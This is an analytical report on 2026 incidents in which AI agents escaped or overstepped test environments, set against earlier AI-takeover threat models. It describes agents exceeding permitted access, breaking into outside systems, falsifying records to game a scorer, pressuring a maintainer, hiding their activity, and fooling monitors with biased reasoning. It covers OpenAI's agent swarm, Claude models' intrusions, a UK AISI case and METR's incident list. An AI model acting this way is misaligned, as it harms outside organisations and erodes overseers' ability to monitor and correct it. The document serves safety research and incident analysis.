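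OpenAI also admits that it missed warnings. As early as late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't realise what the messages meant. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

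OpenAI's main security lesson is that organisations' threat models should no longer rest on the assumption that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, moves through its stages in order, or is limited by how much a few people can keep track of. The company expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately, and recommends several independent barriers so that one failure doesn't expose everything. This advice is sound, but it is also convenient for OpenAI to present the incident as a general change in the threat when OpenAI itself was responsible for some of the causes.

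### What surprised an experienced forecaster

Cotra works on threat models for loss of control and had years earlier written a well-known account of an AI takeover. After the investigation, she listed five things she had got wrong at the start.

She had expected a handful of agents, but there were 1,200. She had thought reports of agents "leaving notes" might refer to files they came across by accident, but the agents had several working message boards. Like most people, she had assumed the agents wanted the answer keys. She hadn't expected them to risk their own results to help others, or to put so much effort into falsifying records.

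The list is useful evidence because it comes from somebody who already took the danger seriously. Her general threat model gave her reason to expect cheating and deception, but it didn't specify how many agents would be involved or what they would try to get from Hugging Face. The list isn't a clean test of her forecasting, however, because she compared the facts with what she had inferred from OpenAI's first short announcement, not with a prediction she had made before July.

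Some experiments required an agent to end its run early or damage its own task so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents that volunteered already expected the scorer to disqualify them because they had seen the flag by an improper route, and many had little of their budget left. The agent that first proposed one such experiment later declined to run a riskier version itself because the likely benefit was too small. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents would accept a loss only if the others stood to gain a lot.

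The help still mattered because some of the experiments gave information only to agents still running after the volunteer had finished. An agent pursuing only its own score had no reason to run them. The investigators also saw no agents using the others' work without contributing.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers this cooperation the main reason for alarm. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) argues that AI systems may coordinate both better and much faster than people. The evidence from July supports him more on speed than on quality. The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. But they also ignored requests to pause, blocked one another's access, and confidently announced false patterns. They never found a general way round the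 scorer during the period the investigators studied.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Many readers took this to mean that a takeover might be months away. She later expanded the passage to explain that she expected agents to be able, within six months, to set up a hidden and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.

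A takeover would need several further steps. The deployment would have to draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as staff handed over more work. Governments and armed forces would also have to start to depend on the same systems. Cotra thinks this sequence is plausible, but she hasn't said when it might happen.

Outsiders could check the forecast about rogue deployments around the end of February 2027, if companies let them look. Nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover, so the 50% figure can't be checked. That figure reflects how much changed in half a year. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the most ambitious cheating in METR's May report involved a single agent and lasted for hours, whereas in July the agents pursued joint projects for five days. But the next steps could be harder than the earlier ones. The July agents falsified records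 to deceive an automated scorer and seldom tried to deceive people. Cotra believes they could easily have deceived people if they had aimed to. METR had found a few months earlier that agents were poor at stealth, which is a reason to doubt that it would have been easy.

Other observers mainly blame bad security. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI turned an embarrassing failure into an advertisement for the power of its models. She says OpenAI switched off safeguards for the test and failed to contain it, and she calls for ordinary remedies such as mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, saying that basic engineering would have prevented the incident and that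 the models had no autonomy or intent. Security researchers cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called the attack loud and said somebody should have stopped it.

Later evidence supports much of this. The message board grew on a service that nobody had designed to keep agents apart, staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and the monitors that might have caught the agents weren't running on the test. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and controls from its public products could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the agents used previously unknown software flaws, so it isn't quite right to say that OpenAI simply left a door open. Klonick wrote a month before the investigators reported, when the number of agents and their joint projects were not yet public.

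Poor security explains why the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them tried. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, written after the reports came out, recommends examining the systems around a model before blaming its alignment. This is persuasive for the falsified records, since an agent should never be able to alter the evidence of what it did. But a company that fixes only the surrounding systems still has agents that will look for the next weakness. Khlaaf denies that the models acted autonomously, which is also hard to reconcile with days of planning that no person directed, whatever one thinks about intent.

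A narrower defence is that the agents were misaligned only in their methods. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner relays the view that the models were trying only to complete their assigned task and took forbidden routes to it. The researcher Herbie Bradley adds that such cheating doesn't imply instrumental convergence. The July record partly supports him. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents waited for it to return, and one guessed that the site was overloaded. None of the motives in the table concerns avoiding shutdown or resisting human control.

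Yet many agents collected access and login details without a specific plan for using them, reasoning that general capabilities might help the group. Cotra sees this as a form of instrumental convergence. It was a modest form, but it shows that a harmless final goal, a test score, didn't keep the agents' methods within bounds.

On either reading, the direct harm was far smaller than in most catastrophe models. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and the harm at Hugging Face was far below the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's model or the million or more deaths in others. The two sides disagree mainly about what the next incident could look like.

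### Comparing the incident with earlier threat models

The table applies the six questions from the start to threat models published before July 2026. It leaves out later texts, such as the Belfer Center's pre-mortem and OpenAI's admission in August that its framework was no longer enough.

| Did it foresee… | Abstract arguments | Generic capabilities | Concrete pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour? | Yes: cheating and gathering access | Yes: cheating and escaping a test environment | Partly: skilled hacking, but mostly by people |
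| The motive? | Yes, in the proxy argument | Yes, in METR's report | Mostly no |
| The setting? | No | Nearly: use inside AI companies | *AI 2027* only, in part |
| The scale? | No | No | *AI 2027*, but by design of the company |
| The date? | No | Roughly, in METR's report | No |
| The severity? | No specific level | Partly | No |

The proxy argument best predicted the cheating, and OpenAI's own review found that training had rewarded some forms of it. The incident also supports the stronger version of the argument, in which a system pursues the score itself. The agents planned around a scorer that existed only in their understanding of the paper, so they weren't just repeating tricks that had worked in training. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments fit the way the agents gathered access, but fit their self-sacrifice less well. Those arguments describe one agent pursuing its own goal, and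 such an agent has little reason to end its run to benefit another unless it thinks its own goal is already lost.

METR's report of May 2026 was more specific. It found that agents cheat most on very hard or impossible tasks, and such tasks drove them to the message board. It also described an agent that accidentally crashed part of METR's testing system and then spent hours trying to hack into METR to restore it. METR deserves credit for this, but it had an advantage over the older texts because it was extending a pattern it had already seen.

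Abstract arguments didn't predict that the incident would start in a company's own test. OpenAI's 2025 framework came close when it warned about escapes from sandboxes, and so did METR with its finding about small rogue deployments inside companies. Neither document emphasized the danger to an outside company.

The detailed cyber threat models did worst on this question because they assume a malicious human. Murray and colleagues begin their calculation with the number of human attackers, and in July there weren't any. Chin's cyber flowchart likewise requires a malicious person to use the AI model. Both describe misuse and weren't presented as covering an accident of this kind, but a company that relied on them alone would have had no reason to examine its own tests.

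The EU's code of practice had listed collusion with other models among the propensities that companies should consider, but without specifying how many agents might collude or why. In *AI 2027*, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model work together inside one company and come to share aims that the company didn't intend, but it was the company that set them to work together. None of the earlier threat models discussed here described agents in separate tests finding one another and forming a group of more than a thousand.

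The omission matters because more agents make it more likely that at least one will succeed. If each of 700 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but a message board lets every agent use the first method that works. A capability test that gives one agent one attempt can't measure the effects of numbers or sharing.

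The July incident supports METR's forecast that rogue deployments would become more robust, because it came within two months of the forecast and was much bigger than anything in METR's report. It is less clear that the agents had set up a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched them and supplied their computing power. But what they did together was unauthorised, and for almost eight weeks after late May, staff noticed parts of it without understanding the whole.

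METR had also judged that agents couldn't withstand a determined effort to find and stop them. Once OpenAI investigated the alert on 19 July, it needed about a day to connect the agents with Hugging Face and begin shutting the tests down. That fits METR's judgement, although the agents weren't trying hard to hide from people. The external review of DeepMind's safety case had argued in April that a model can do harm without exceptional stealth if oversight is weak. The July agents were conspicuous and still did damage, though far less than that review's threshold for severe harm.

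## Claude's break-ins during tests and the records of smaller incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes four incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. Each run involved only one agent, so the attacks were much simpler than the one on Hugging Face. The incidents are useful mainly because Anthropic reran parts of them with altered evidence, which reveals more about their causes than a transcript can.

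### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

In late July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The AI agent it used for the search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in that set in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

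All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products.

| Model | What happened | How the model described its target |
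|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut itself off from its assigned target, then entered an outsider's system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on a timer, then entered an unrelated system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
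| Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |

### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The models had read that they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat everything they found as simulated. The newest of the three models also stopped on its own once it recognised that a company was real.

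A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

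The strongest evidence came from rerunning the transcripts. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed the clues and let the model continue, while another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses. When they added signs of the real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the code, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If Mythos 5 had attacked because of an honest mistake, correcting the mistake should have made it go ahead less often.

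Mythos 5 stopped using its original route only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits worked 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next step, but 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Researchers also paused the transcript and questioned the model. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers soon after choosing its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the code. It admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private (27% compared with 13%). When researchers asked why it was continuing despite an admitted risk, in 56% of cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back.

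In another comparison, separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed each piece of evidence without its context and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the original model had read that it was offline and so had a legitimate reason to interpret the same evidence differently.

The study of the model's internal activity was the least conclusive. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool's text indicated that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce made-up text, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

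The reruns also weakened July's most encouraging finding. When researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%, chance of stopping within 200 actions. But if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

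Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut its rate of interacting with the company's system from 69% to 23% (mostly harmless reading), and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Only teaching Opus 4.7 to recognise the real internet would therefore not have solved the problem.

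The July diagnosis had some basis but was incomplete. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed. The experiments show that sealing them would have prevented the damage without changing how the models behave when a seal fails.

### Possible causes in training

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains part of the recklessness. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, most or all of which allowed cheating, and tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This supports the proxy argument, because the flawed rewards strengthened cheating and the habit carried over to a new setting.

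Biased reasoning fits that explanation less well. Mild forms of it fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently. Anthropic suggests instead that because many training tasks are simulations, a model that is unsure about its surroundings may learn to assume they are fake. That would resemble goal misgeneralisation, since an assumption that was correct in training became dangerous outside it.

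Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed too. The company trained two versions, and the training for one included early tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

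This bears on Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are much harder to build than merely attractive ones. In this case a somewhat safer version already existed, but Anthropic passed it over because it was obviously less usable and looked only slightly safer in the company's tests.

### Replication rates

Anthropic next built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

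Anthropic gives three reasons why these rates are poor forecasts of behaviour in ordinary use. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. And whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had said, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The same model might be more careful with real people, although Mythos 5's record gives little reason to expect that.

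The second gap matters a great deal. If, for illustration, one real task in 100,000 creates these conditions and Mythos 5 behaves as it did in the simulation, it would do something severely harmful about eight times in a million tasks. If one task in 1,000 creates them, it would do so about 820 times in a million.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the absolute rates, but they show less progress than the headline figures suggest. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, both lower than those of the newer models. Mythos 5's rate was unusually high, and its successors have mostly returned to the earlier range. In a separate test of whether models try to break out of a sandbox, Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on that test too, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's chart, at 70% compared with 59% for Mythos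 5.

### Known faults in untested conditions

Anthropic argues that the incidents involved more severe forms of known problems. Before the assessment, it had reported that Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business exercise after calling it unethical, and that Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. But Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal how severe the problems were in Mythos 5. None of its hacking exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

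The company had therefore described the faults correctly but had not explained when they would become dangerous. A pathway analysis could have done so by listing the conditions, such as a false statement about internet access, a live connection, an impossible task, a real organisation that resembles the target and a very long run. But these five conditions alone have 32 combinations, each needing many runs, and no company can test every combination of all the conditions that might matter.

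It could have started with impossible tasks, since METR had already linked them to cheating. Anthropic also had reason to expect broken tasks. In an overhaul that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks. It has since added an impossible hacking exercise to its pre-release tests.

Biased reasoning also weakens a safeguard that METR found reassuring, the ability of monitors to read a model's plans. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic says its newer real-time monitors reliably catch such behaviour, though it built them after the incidents.

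### The UK AI Security Institute's case

UK AISI had its own incident in late July, though in this case it had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

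In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. Security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic had stressed that its four incidents involved no concealment and no coordination between agents. The UK case involved some of both. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages and materials that later agents found and used, so the nine runs were not independent.

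Faulty instructions sometimes led the agents to believe there was no permitted solution, but UK AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the case at AISI with experiments much like Anthropic's. They edited the summary Mythos 5 used to track its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. With about four of these added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

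This looks worse than Anthropic's finding that a flat statement stopped the original attack. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic put its statement immediately before the next step, and its reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. In either case, what a model says about an action is a poor predictor of whether it will take that action. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would hurt real people.

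Only Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it has noticed the simulation.

Rankings of models also depend on the scenario. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in another kind of exercise. So a company that fixes the behaviour seen in one incident can't assume it has fixed the wider tendency.

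UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. By early December, METR doesn't seem to have published findings on either Anthropic's incidents or AISI's. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's comments on a separate Anthropic document. It relies on that document alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Until METR reports on the incidents, the account of Anthropic's four comes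 almost entirely from Anthropic, which built the models.

### METR's list of 44 incidents

Most known cases of agents defying their users are much smaller. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which accompanies its May report, lists 44. METR scored each for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

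Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within their task, and the highest covers those that could resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A Claude model then ranked the incidents within each tier. It judged overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

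Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

That conclusion partly reflects how incidents get onto the list. An agent that erased the evidence would probably not appear on it. Suppose there were 80 clumsy incidents, each with a 50% chance of discovery, and 20 well-hidden ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, the list would contain 40 clumsy incidents and one well-hidden one. Well-hidden incidents would make up about 2% of the list but 20% of all incidents.

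The totals also depend on where the incidents came from. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 successful cases of cheating and kept the ones it considered most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that remained anonymous. Anthropic's models dominate the public cases at least partly because Anthropic published more detail. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

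The summer's incidents confirm that whether an intrusion is discovered depends on who is looking. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so a database built from victims' reports would have missed both cases.

Public records may also lack basic facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*, which covers the Mythos 5 case, notes that Anthropic had not disclosed when it happened. Organisations also count incidents differently. Anthropic counted four runs against one company as a single incident, while AISI counted 19 actions in ten runs as one. METR's definition of overreach is hard to apply to Mythos 5 because it requires an agent to have exceeded its task knowingly, and it remains uncertain whether Mythos 5 did.

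None of these records gives a reliable rate. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its runs at AISI. The second figure is nearly 5,000 times the first, mainly because Anthropic's total includes runs by many models in tests that gave them no opportunity to misbehave. A useful rate would cover only runs in which an agent had both an opportunity and a reason to do so.

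### The six questions

The table compares these incidents with the threat models published before July 2026.

| Did it foresee… | Abstract arguments | Generic capabilities | Concrete pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour? | Partly: harmful means to a goal, but not the biased reading of evidence | Mostly: METR had described overreach and deception | Mostly no: people directed the attacks |
| The motive? | Yes, in the proxy argument | Yes: finishing a hard task | No |
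| The setting? | No | Partly: tests and company computers, but with an escape | No |
| The scale? | Yes for single agents, by default | Yes for single agents, but not for the sharing in the UK case | No |
| The date? | No | No | No |
| The severity? | No specific level | Roughly: METR's list held milder cases | No: they concerned much larger harms |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, before METR had finished its assessment, so METR's report can't be counted as having predicted it. The report's description of the motive was still accurate for the later incidents.

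Thresholds for hacking skill would have helped little. The models didn't have to break out of anything, and in the three incidents Anthropic described in July, they used basic techniques against weakly protected systems. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 hard software tasks and found an advance roughly in line with the existing trend. That may well have been an accurate measure of the model's capability, but the test didn't measure its propensity.

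The abstract arguments fit the models' motives in some incidents but not in others. Mythos 5 looked for money and online accounts because they would help it finish its task, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. Both would also expect an agent to try to keep itself running, but the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its own run eight times and continued because a fault in Anthropic's software kept it from quitting. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to give up without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.
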